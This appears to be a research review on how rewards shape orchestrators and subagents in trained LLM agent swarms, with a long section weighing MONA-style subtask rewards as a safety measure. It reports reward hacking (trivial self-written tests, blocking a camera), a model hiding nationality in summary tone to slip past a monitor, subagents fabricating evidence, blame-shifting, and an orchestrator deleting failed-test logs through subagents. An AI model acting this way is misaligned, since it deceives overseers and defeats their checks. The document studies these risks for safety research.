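When a judge scores messages, a subagent may earn a higher reward by writing longer ones. Zhang lists this as a recurring failure and says it has appeared in systems where agents debate, but gives no measurements. Wu and colleagues' judge reads at most 6,000 characters of a report, so anything beyond that can't improve the label. The limit could also cut off a warning at the end of an honest report.

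Rewards for tool use can lead to needless calls. Zhang's survey mentions this risk but doesn't measure it, and says MATPO avoids it by making the tool reward depend on the final outcome. But MATPO adds the tool reward to the accuracy reward, so a team can earn the tool reward even when its answer is wrong. The tool reward is based on the success rate of calls, so extra calls can't increase it without limit, but they can make up for failed ones. If a subagent makes one valid call and one invalid one, eight more simple calls that succeed raise its success rate from 50% to 90%. This adds 0.02 to the team's reward when no other subagent makes calls.

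A one-time bonus, such as the one Xu and colleagues give for opening a web page, limits the problem more because opening a second unnecessary page earns nothing. The team can still collect the bonus by opening one page it doesn't need.

### Reports written for a judge

A subagent may also learn which phrases earn higher scores from a judge. To counter this, Wu and colleagues instruct the judge to treat an unsupported guess as neutral, even if it matches the reference answer, and a report that fabricates evidence as harmful.

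With LEAD-RL, the share of reports labeled helpful rose from 27.1% to 31.5%, and the share labeled harmful fell from 12.9% to 9.9%. These labels follow the same rubric used in training, so part of the change could come from subagents learning to satisfy the judge. Final answers also became more accurate, which is better evidence that the reports improved because accuracy is measured against reference answers.

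The rubric still allows free-riding. A neutral report keeps the team's advantage, so a subagent that finds nothing useful and admits it shares the credit if its team wins. About 59% of reports after training were neutral. The false claim about two official sources in the earlier example could also earn credit this way. If the search log exceeds the 8,000 characters that the judge can read, the judge may be unable to disprove the claim and may label the report neutral. Training would then reinforce the claim whenever the team wins.

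### Shifting blame

An orchestrator benefits from shifting blame only if its own reward depends on who caused a failure. Under a shared outcome reward, it loses the same amount whoever caused the failure. But a developer might add a judge that excuses the orchestrator whenever a subagent's report contains an error. The orchestrator could then leave the 2017 date out of its prompt, receive a report that wrongly lists Te Urewera, and escape the penalty. Over time, training could favor vague prompts, or subtasks so hard that the subagent is likely to be blamed.

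This risk is theoretical so far, and none of the training experiments here measured it. Wu and colleagues avoid it by always giving the orchestrator the full team advantage, whatever the judge decides about the reports. A subagent's careless search therefore still counts against the orchestrator, even when its prompt was good. A developer who wants to exempt the orchestrator from this penalty could first send its stored prompts to a much stronger subagent. If the reports still contain the same errors, the prompts are probably the cause.

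## What developers report about trained agent swarms

Outsiders can't tell from a swarm's performance which instances learned from which score, or whether the developer trained any model to work in a swarm, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes. Moonshot AI specifies which role it trained, at least for the first version of its Agent Swarm.

### Kimi K2.5

For Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, Moonshot used PARL to train the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen. The launch announcement for *Kimi K2.5* gives limits of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. In the technical report, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot compares the swarm with the same model working alone:

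| Benchmark | Alone | Alone, discarding old context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (item-level F1) | 72.7% | Not reported | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | Not reported | 58.3% |

Item-level F1 measures how well the individual cells of a table match the reference. The technical report's introduction gives the single agent's WideSearch score as 72.8%. Moonshot designed the tasks in its own benchmark to reward parallel work, such as reading more than 100 documents, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

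Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp came from avoiding a full context. The swarm beat the single agent by 17.8 percentage points, but a single agent that discarded its history whenever the context grew too long recovered 14.3 of those points. The remaining 3.5-point difference is based on one run of each system. On WideSearch, the single agent did not discard its history, and Moonshot counted any task that overflowed its context as a failure. Some of the swarm's 6.3-point lead may therefore come from tasks on which the single agent ran out of context.

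The swarm could also do more work than the single agent. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator was limited to 15 steps and each subagent to 100, so ten subagents could take 1,000 steps between them. Moonshot doesn't compare the total tokens the swarm and the single agent used. It also doesn't report results for a swarm with an untrained orchestrator, so readers can't separate the benefit of PARL from the benefit of having subagents at all.

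The reported latency reduction of up to 4.5 times is in the time needed to reach a given score on WideSearch. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7.0 times a reference time, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. The reduction benefits someone waiting for an answer, but it doesn't measure cost.

Subagents frozen during PARL may still have incentives from earlier training, but Moonshot doesn't specify which rewards it used to train those checkpoints. In K2.5's other reinforcement learning, Moonshot used automatic outcome scores for agentic tasks and judge models for open-ended ones. A subagent could therefore have learned earlier, while working alone, to do whatever raised the final score of a whole task.

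The subagents in use may also differ from the frozen ones used in training. Moonshot says the subagents in its tests were based on K2.5, and it released one final checkpoint. If a user runs both roles on that checkpoint, the subagents use weights shaped partly by the orchestrator's training.

### K2.6 and K3

In April 2026, Moonshot released K2.6 and raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. At those limits, each subagent averages about 13 steps, compared with 15 for K2.5, so the larger swarm does more subtasks rather than longer ones. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the main agent handles only 15 steps. If so, subagents take more than 99% of the steps in a full-sized run, and their behavior depends mostly on training that Moonshot hasn't described.

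Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, confirms that K2.6 uses PARL with frozen subagents. It describes the parallelism part of PARL's reward as "true parallelism achieved", whereas for K2.5 that part rewarded the orchestrator for starting subagents. The page gives no formulas, so it is unclear whether Moonshot changed this reward or only its description.

The help page gives BrowseComp accuracy of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for a swarm, far below the scores for K2.5. These figures are hard to use because the page doesn't name the model or the test settings. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a later version of the page, repeats them although the product now runs on Kimi K3. It also warns that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

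The later page still describes PARL and frozen subagents, but Moonshot carried this text over from the K2.6 version, so it is weak evidence of how K3 was trained. The abstract of the K3 technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but doesn't mention subagents.

Two outside summaries of the full report, Diogenes's *Kimi K3* and genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, add that Moonshot trained nine specialist models and then trained a single model to imitate all nine (distillation). Neither summary mentions a reward for subagents, so it remains unconfirmed whether Moonshot froze K3's subagents and which reward it used for the swarm.

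If one of the nine specialists learned to orchestrate, distillation could pass its habits into the weights that K3 uses as a subagent.

Moonshot AI acknowledges a related problem in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Because training emphasized long and difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. For example, a subagent with the same weights, asked for North Island national parks without a date, might choose a date instead of reporting that the prompt omitted it. Moonshot describes the problem in general terms and gives no measurements for subagents.

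In one example from the announcement, K3 used more than 20 subagents at once to analyze gravitational-wave data, but the benchmark table has no separate swarm results. K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp when software condensed its context at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% with a million-token context and no condensing. Both scores are well above the K2.5 swarm's 78.4%. Avoiding a full context is therefore a weaker reason to use subagents on this benchmark than it was before, though the models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that subagents have stopped helping.

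### Swarms without a disclosed training method

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, improved its swarm by changing the software around the models. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes planners that divide a goal and workers that carry out the pieces. Cursor had its old and new swarms rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation, using the same models and amount of time. The new swarm passed more of a hidden test suite with every combination of models. With Grok 4.5, it reached 80% in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old swarm before its second hour.

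The models were the same in both swarms, so training can't explain the improvement. In some runs, an expensive model planned and a cheaper one did the work. Every combination of models reached similar quality, but the costs differed widely. Lin suspects that separate contexts help more than parallel work does, because planners don't have to keep track of low-level details and workers don't have to keep track of the whole plan. But the experiment compares two swarms and doesn't include a single agent for comparison.

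Lin does not disclose any reward for the worker role. When Cursor's workers run on another company's model, their incentives come mainly from that company's training, and Cursor's prompts can only build on that training.

Google also describes its swarm as a product feature. *Swarm (/swarm)*, the documentation for a preview in Google's Antigravity coding tool, describes named agents that divide a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work. The verifier can catch mistakes during a task, but it would shape the agents' incentives in training only if Google also used its judgments as a reward. The documentation doesn't disclose a reward for any of the roles.

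OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code offer subagents too, but that doesn't settle whether either company trains its models in the subagent role.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026) tested whether teams do better only because they use more computation in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The single agent could use all of its tokens in one call, while a team had to divide them among its workers.

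They tested four models on FRAMES and on MuSiQue questions that require four linked facts, with five kinds of team. In the parallel version, which is closest to an orchestrator with subagents, a planner divided the question, workers answered the parts separately, and another instance combined the answers. In the sequential version, workers took turns and passed messages forward. In the debate version, two agents answered and then criticized each other. Average accuracy across the models and benchmarks was:

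| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Parallel subtasks | Sequential steps | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, the models produced hardly any useful reasoning. The single agent led at every higher limit, but its lead over the best team shrank to 0.3 points at 10,000 tokens. The best team at that limit gave each worker a different role, such as solver or skeptic. The results are evidence that these teams had no general advantage, but weaker evidence that single agents are much better.

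An equal limit on thinking tokens also doesn't guarantee equal use. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 33.1% of questions correctly as a single agent and used an average of about 260 visible thinking tokens. As a sequential team, it answered 28.7% correctly and used about 530, although Tran and Kiela caution that counts of Gemini's thinking tokens are approximate. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

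Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context, and $M$ the messages that agents write from that context. The data processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A report can't reveal more about the answer than the context it summarizes, so an ideal reader of the full context would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the reports.

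Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, and the inequality doesn't rule out an advantage for teams when a single agent reads its context badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the context of Qwen3-30B. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team did clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't put the team ahead.

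These experiments don't show how the Agent Swarm would perform at an equal budget. The agents had no tools, so every team started with the same information as the single agent. In a web search, subagents gather pages that the orchestrator has never read, and those pages may not fit into one context. The teams also worked from prompts alone, without training in their roles. Extra computation is still a plausible explanation for many reported gains. Tran and Kiela note that in 2025 Anthropic attributed much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems to it.

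By contrast, *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that a swarm did better than isolated agents with the same instructions, tools and quota in a search for materials with unusual electronic properties. The paper attributes this to broader searching, combining ideas, and agents building on each other's findings. If the quota applied to each agent, though, a swarm of 48 had a far larger total quota than any one isolated agent.

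Adding agents helped only up to a point. On the first of the paper's two physical models, the best score rose from 7.06 with 5 agents to 10.56 with 18, and then only to 10.76 with 48. On the second, the best score was 16.29 with 5 agents and 16.05 with 48.

### What an outsider would need to know

To judge a subagent's incentives, an outsider needs to know which weights it runs on, whether the developer ever trained on its tokens, and which score those tokens received. If the subagent is frozen, the outsider also needs to know how the developer trained it beforehand.

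The documents described above answer only some of these questions:

| System | Did training update the subagent role? | Reward for the subagent role | Comparison with a single agent at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Not during PARL | None during PARL; earlier rewards not specified | None |
| Kimi K2.6 | Not during PARL, according to a help page | None during PARL; earlier rewards not specified | None |
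| Kimi K3 | Unconfirmed | None disclosed | None |
| Cursor's swarm | No training described | None disclosed | None, but Cursor compares costs between swarms |
| Google's Antigravity swarm | No training described | None disclosed | None |

Without releasing any data or code, Moonshot could easily publish some of the missing information, such as whether the frozen checkpoints had been trained on outcome rewards and whether the deployed subagents use the orchestrator's final weights.

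Outsiders can also run the earlier prompt test for planning on models with public weights, such as K2.5 and K3. This would measure how the released model behaves as a subagent, but wouldn't identify which part of its training produced the behavior. To identify that, they would also need the earlier checkpoints that served as frozen subagents, and Moonshot released only the final checkpoint for K2.5.

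## Whether to restrict subagents to subtask rewards for safety

A shared outcome reward can train a subagent to influence the orchestrator in ways nobody asked for. One possible remedy is to train each subagent only on how well it did its own subtask, with no credit or blame for what the orchestrator or the other subagents do later.

Suppose subagent $k$ receives prompt $p_k$, leaves a log $\ell_k$ of its searches and other actions, and writes report $y_k$. Its tokens contribute

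$$\big(S(p_k,\ell_k,y_k)-b_k\big)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^k\mid s_t^k)$$

to the update, where $S$ is the subtask grade and $b_k$ is the average grade of other attempts at the same subtask. The final score doesn't appear, but it could still affect the subagent indirectly. A strict version of the proposal therefore adds three conditions:

- The grader gives its grade before any other instance acts on the report.
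- Nobody trains the grader to predict final scores.
- The subagents have their own weights, which the orchestrator's training never changes.

Restricting subagents to subtask rewards is different from freezing them. Frozen subagents can't improve, because they get no training signal at all, not even the useful one about the subtask. Limits on tools or information change what a subagent can do or know, but not what training reinforces. A subagent without web access can still learn to hide its doubts if that raises the final score. The proposal restricts only the rewards, so a subagent may have every tool and read the user's whole question.

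### The case for narrower rewards

The main benefit of using only subtask rewards is that training no longer favors a report for its effect on the orchestrator. If a subagent falsely claims to have checked two official sources, a shared score reinforces the claim whenever it leads the orchestrator to produce better tables. A subtask grade is fixed before the orchestrator reads the report, so the false claim earns no reward unless the grader also believes it.

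The proposal should also reduce the pressure for hidden coordination. Copies of a model might come to signal each other with wording that a human reader would take for ordinary prose. A shared score reinforces both writing and reading such a signal when it helps the team, whereas subtask grades don't reward the writer when another copy understands it.

A narrower reward is also easier to audit. An auditor can test whether a subtask grader penalizes honest caveats by deleting the caveats from 100 stored reports and comparing the grades. With a shared outcome reward, the auditor would have to run the orchestrator several times on both versions of every report, because the final score varies from run to run.

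The general argument predates agent teams. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun contrast outcome-based systems, which learn from final results, with process-based systems, which consist of steps that people can understand and supervise directly. They expect outcome-based systems to eventually game whatever measures their success, and would rather have each component "optimized based on how well it accomplishes its local role". They credit the ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

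Ought places Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialized services replace one general agent, between process-based and outcome-based systems. Each service has a clear role but learns from the outcome of its own work. Subagents with subtask rewards would be services of this kind, because they are graded on the finished subtask and are free to choose how to do it.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* claims that grading each step of a model's reasoning has a safety benefit because it directly trains the model to reason in ways people endorse. But step-by-step grades don't shorten the horizon by themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds later rewards to the return of earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model therefore learns a process that looks good and also produces a high final score. Adding subtask grades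 to a shared outcome reward creates the same problem.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, favors a version that does shorten the horizon, which *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) describes. The AI thinks in isolation and then proposes an action. Auditors grade some proposals before anyone carries them out, and each update affects only the thinking since the previous action. Training therefore can't reinforce a small real-world grab for money or influence just because it worked.

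### MONA's three environments

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). In state $s$, it trains the model to choose

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training ignores all later rewards, so the only foresight it reinforces is the overseer's. The overseer can take as long as it likes to consider an action, but it must not look at what actually happens next.

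In each of three environments, Farquhar and colleagues trained models with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning. The two methods used the same rewards at every step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests that covered the problem properly.

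In the loan environment, the model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

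The model from ordinary training exceeded that limit, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on it. Ordinary training still produced the hidden signal in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, so the monitor's penalty was not the reason the signal was hidden.

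The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and score twice. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the fully myopic agent did not. MONA also trained the behavior out of an agent that initially blocked the camera every time. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

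Of the three, the loan environment is most like delegation, because the second step reads only what the first step wrote, as an orchestrator reads a report. Farquhar and colleagues also gave the summaries to a frozen copy of the original model. Early in ordinary training, the copy's decisions were not much worse than the trained model's, so the tone of the summaries influenced a reader with no special training. Later, the trained model's decisions were much better than the copy's. This suggests that the trained model had developed a code between its two steps that the copy only partly understood, although the MONA model had a similar lead over the copy just from learning to make better decisions.

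A test with two agents was inconclusive. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some used their opening bids to signal their spending limits (0.0001 for a high limit, 0.01 for a low one). But they always returned to normal competition, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspect problems with the training setup, so the result is weak evidence either way about whether long horizons produce collusion between instances.

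### A partial replication

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published result and then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one:

| Agent | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the neural network training behind it. The learned approval in the third row came from two classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and one predicting hacking. Its agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack,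 so the third row doesn't show that learned approval is safe. The short training may explain the low success rate, so learned approval could still work.

### How far MONA applies to subagents

A developer could apply MONA to a team by treating each subtask as one step, the subtask grade as the overseer's approval, and any rewards that come after the subagent's report as the later rewards that training ignores. MONA's result about incentives still applies, so if nothing that happens after the report affects the subagent's reward, training gives the subagent no incentive to control what happens then.

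But a subtask is much longer than a step in MONA, which ends whenever the environment responds. A subagent that runs twenty searches takes twenty such steps, and the subtask reward covers all of them, so the subagent can still learn reward hacks that take several steps. For example, a coding subagent that writes both the tests and the program could learn the same hack of writing trivial tests. Karnofsky's version also keeps the AI isolated during each step, whereas a subagent may edit files or send requests throughout its subtask.

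A developer could divide the subtask into smaller pieces and grade each one, though this requires more grading. The right size for a piece depends on how many steps the easiest hack takes, which a developer usually won't know in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues made the camera harder to block, longer horizons became safe.

MONA also covers every decision its agent makes. The proposal for subagents exempts the orchestrator, which decides what the whole team does.

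### Lost cooperation and unforeseen strategies

Narrow rewards can discourage useful cooperation. In the number-pooling experiment by Jha and colleagues, teams learned to coordinate with a shared reward but not with individual ones. A subtask grade can reward a subagent for sharing what others are known to need, but not for help that neither the orchestrator nor the grader thought to ask for.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a blunder. MONA would probably not have learned the move, because an overseer would not have approved it. However, they prove that if the approval reflects the future rewards an expert would earn, an ideal MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, so the method can do better than imitation. In 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and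 intended it for much more capable ones.

Byrnes expects the loss of capability to be very large for advanced AI, perhaps so large that the system can't do anything important. The argument assumes that such AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and Byrnes says it may not apply to language models. It also seems weaker for most subagents than for a single general agent, because a grader can judge whether a list of parks is accurate without being able to plan the whole project. The argument is stronger for open-ended subtasks, such as designing an experiment.

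### Graders that subagents can fool

A subagent can still game its grader, for example by padding its answers or sounding more confident than the evidence supports. Byrnes expects explanations written for auditors to gradually become manipulative, and to become disinformation where the auditors can't check the facts. Byrnes still considers this much less dangerous than training an AI to manipulate people into helping it escape, and so accepts that the method solves the narrower problem it is meant for.

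The defense of MONA is that a dishonest act within one step is easier to catch than a plan spread over many steps. For subagents, this is true only if the grader can check their work. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. An orchestrator could follow this rule by delegating smaller subtasks, but it would then have to write more prompts and read more reports.

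### The orchestrator and the team as a whole

The orchestrator still trains on the final score, so it may learn to plan for distant results and use obedient subagents to reach them. Suppose that deleting the record of a failed test would raise the final score in a programming task. The orchestrator could ask one subagent to list recent log files and another to delete the files on that list. Both subagents would earn full reward, and the team could pursue a long-term goal without either of them planning beyond its own subtask.

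Defenders of the proposal can reply that it concentrates the problem in the orchestrator. The orchestrator has to express its plan in prompts that a monitor can read, and no subagent has learned to help disguise the plan. This helps only if someone monitors the prompts together, because each looks harmless alone. A grader could also receive the user's original request and mark down deletions that the request doesn't call for. It would then judge more than the subtask, but it still wouldn't have to wait for the outcome.

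The final outcome can also influence subagents through the developer's own choices. If a developer trains eight sets of subagents on subtask grades and keeps the set whose teams score highest, the final score has helped select the subagents' weights. This pressure is much weaker than training on a shared score, which makes thousands of updates, while a choice among eight options carries at most three bits of information. But the effects of repeated selection would add up over many model generations. Ought expects strong pressure to tune the components of most systems for overall results, since this almost always improves whichever metric the developer is tracking.

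### When approval brings the long horizon back

A grader can make subagents more useful by grading each report on how much it is likely to help later steps. But the better these grades predict the final score, the more they resemble a shared outcome reward, as the learned rewards in Optimas do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA with ideal approval finds a policy that is optimal for the original long-term reward. They present this as evidence that MONA can be competitive, but if the original reward is flawed, the policy exploits the same flaws.

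The safety benefit therefore depends on the grader refusing credit for success that comes about in ways it doesn't understand or endorse. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies their ranking to a subagent's report:

| How the overseer forms its approval | Equivalent for a report on national parks |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help it finish the task itself | The grader judges whether it could complete the table from this report |
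| Predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues | The grader judges how useful the report will be to the orchestrator |
| Asks a more powerful predictor | A stronger model forecasts the final score |
| Finishes the task itself and checks the result | A separate frozen model completes the table, and a grader scores it |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | A copy of the orchestrator completes the table in a test environment |
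| Uses the real outcome | The team receives its final score |

Farquhar and colleagues tested the fourth option in the loan environment. They had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, then used the quality of that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. The same could happen if a developer trains subagents with a frozen orchestrator and rewards their reports according to the tables it produces.

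Using the orchestrator as the grader is risky for a similar reason. It may at first judge usefulness in ways a person would endorse, but training on final scores teaches it which reports tend to precede success, even when those reports are misleading. A separate grader trained on human judgments of accuracy avoids this problem, though it will miss some of what makes a report useful.

Even approval that people fully understand might encourage long-term goals. Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes scheming more likely, whether the episodes are long or are short but designed to induce long-term optimization. A subagent graded highly for anticipating the next ten stages of a project may become good at long-term planning, even though its own episode ends when it submits its report. Grading the report on accuracy and completeness carries less of this risk.

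No choice of reward removes goals that a model already has. Byrnes considers such goals a massive unsolved problem and notes that long private reasoning within a step still trains a model in planning, self-awareness and predicting auditors. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, citing the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

### Intermediate designs

A developer doesn't have to choose between a fully shared reward and the strict proposal:

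| Design | Pressure it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen subagents | All new training pressure on subagents | Habits from earlier training | Subagents stop improving |
| Separate weights, shared outcome reward | Direct carry-over from the orchestrator's training | Reward for steering the orchestrator | Memory, and less transfer of skill |
| Mixed subtask and final reward | Some pressure towards faults that the grader can detect | Reward for deception that it can't detect | A grader, and a weight to tune |
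| Subtask rewards only for subagents with risky tools | The final score's pressure on those subagents | The same pressure on all other subagents | A grader and a second set of subagent weights |
| Subtask rewards for all subagents, separate weights | The final score's pressure on every subagent | Gaming of the grader | Graders for every kind of subtask, and some lost cooperation |

In every row, the orchestrator keeps its long horizon.

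Freezing the subagents looks like the best option when they are already competent. Like the strict proposal, it avoids training them on the final score at all, and it needs no subtask grader. Moonshot AI froze the subagents of its Agent Swarm for stability and clearer credit assignment, so a developer can get this safety benefit even when freezing for other reasons. If the subagents need more skill, the developer could first train them on subtask grades alone, then freeze them while the orchestrator trains. They would have to start from a model without much training on long-task outcomes, or they would keep the habits learned from that training.

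Giving subagents separate weights from the orchestrator does little for safety on its own, because a shared outcome reward still trains the subagents to steer the orchestrator. Separate weights matter mainly when subagents receive subtask rewards, because with shared weights the orchestrator's training would carry over into the subagents. Mixing subtask and outcome rewards still reinforces deception that helps the team and that the grader misses.

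Restricting only the subagents with risky tools, such as deleting files or sending messages, to subtask rewards would limit the loss of cooperation. If 5 of 50 subagents have such tools, the other 45 can still learn from the team's result. But those 45 can influence risky actions through their reports. For example, a search subagent might overstate its confidence that a backup is obsolete, which might lead the orchestrator to order the backup deleted. The subagent with the delete tool would then carry out what looks like a reasonable request. The design therefore needs an independent check on any report that leads to a risky action.

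### Tests on language model subagents

Researchers have tested parts of the proposal only in separate experiments. Gandhi and colleagues trained language model subagents on their own subtask scores, and the agents completed more tasks than when trained on the top-level score. Their agents shared weights across levels, and the experiments measured task success but not whether subagents misled the agents that called them. Farquhar and colleagues measured hidden signals and reward hacking, but in a single model that took two steps in sequence.

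Safety receives little attention in research on training teams of agents. In Zhang's map of representative work up to May 2026, only the safety benchmarks address it directly, and none of the training methods do.

A developer could easily adapt the loan environment to test this directly. A subagent would summarize each application, and an orchestrator with separate weights would decide from the summary. The developer would train one subagent on the score for the final decision, train another on an independent grade for accuracy and neutral wording, and keep a third frozen. Changing only the nationality on stored applications would then show whether each subagent had learned to pass it on. A fourth subagent could train on the orchestrator's own grades. If nationality affected decisions with this subagent but not with the independently graded one, the final score would be influencing the subagent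 through the orchestrator's grades.
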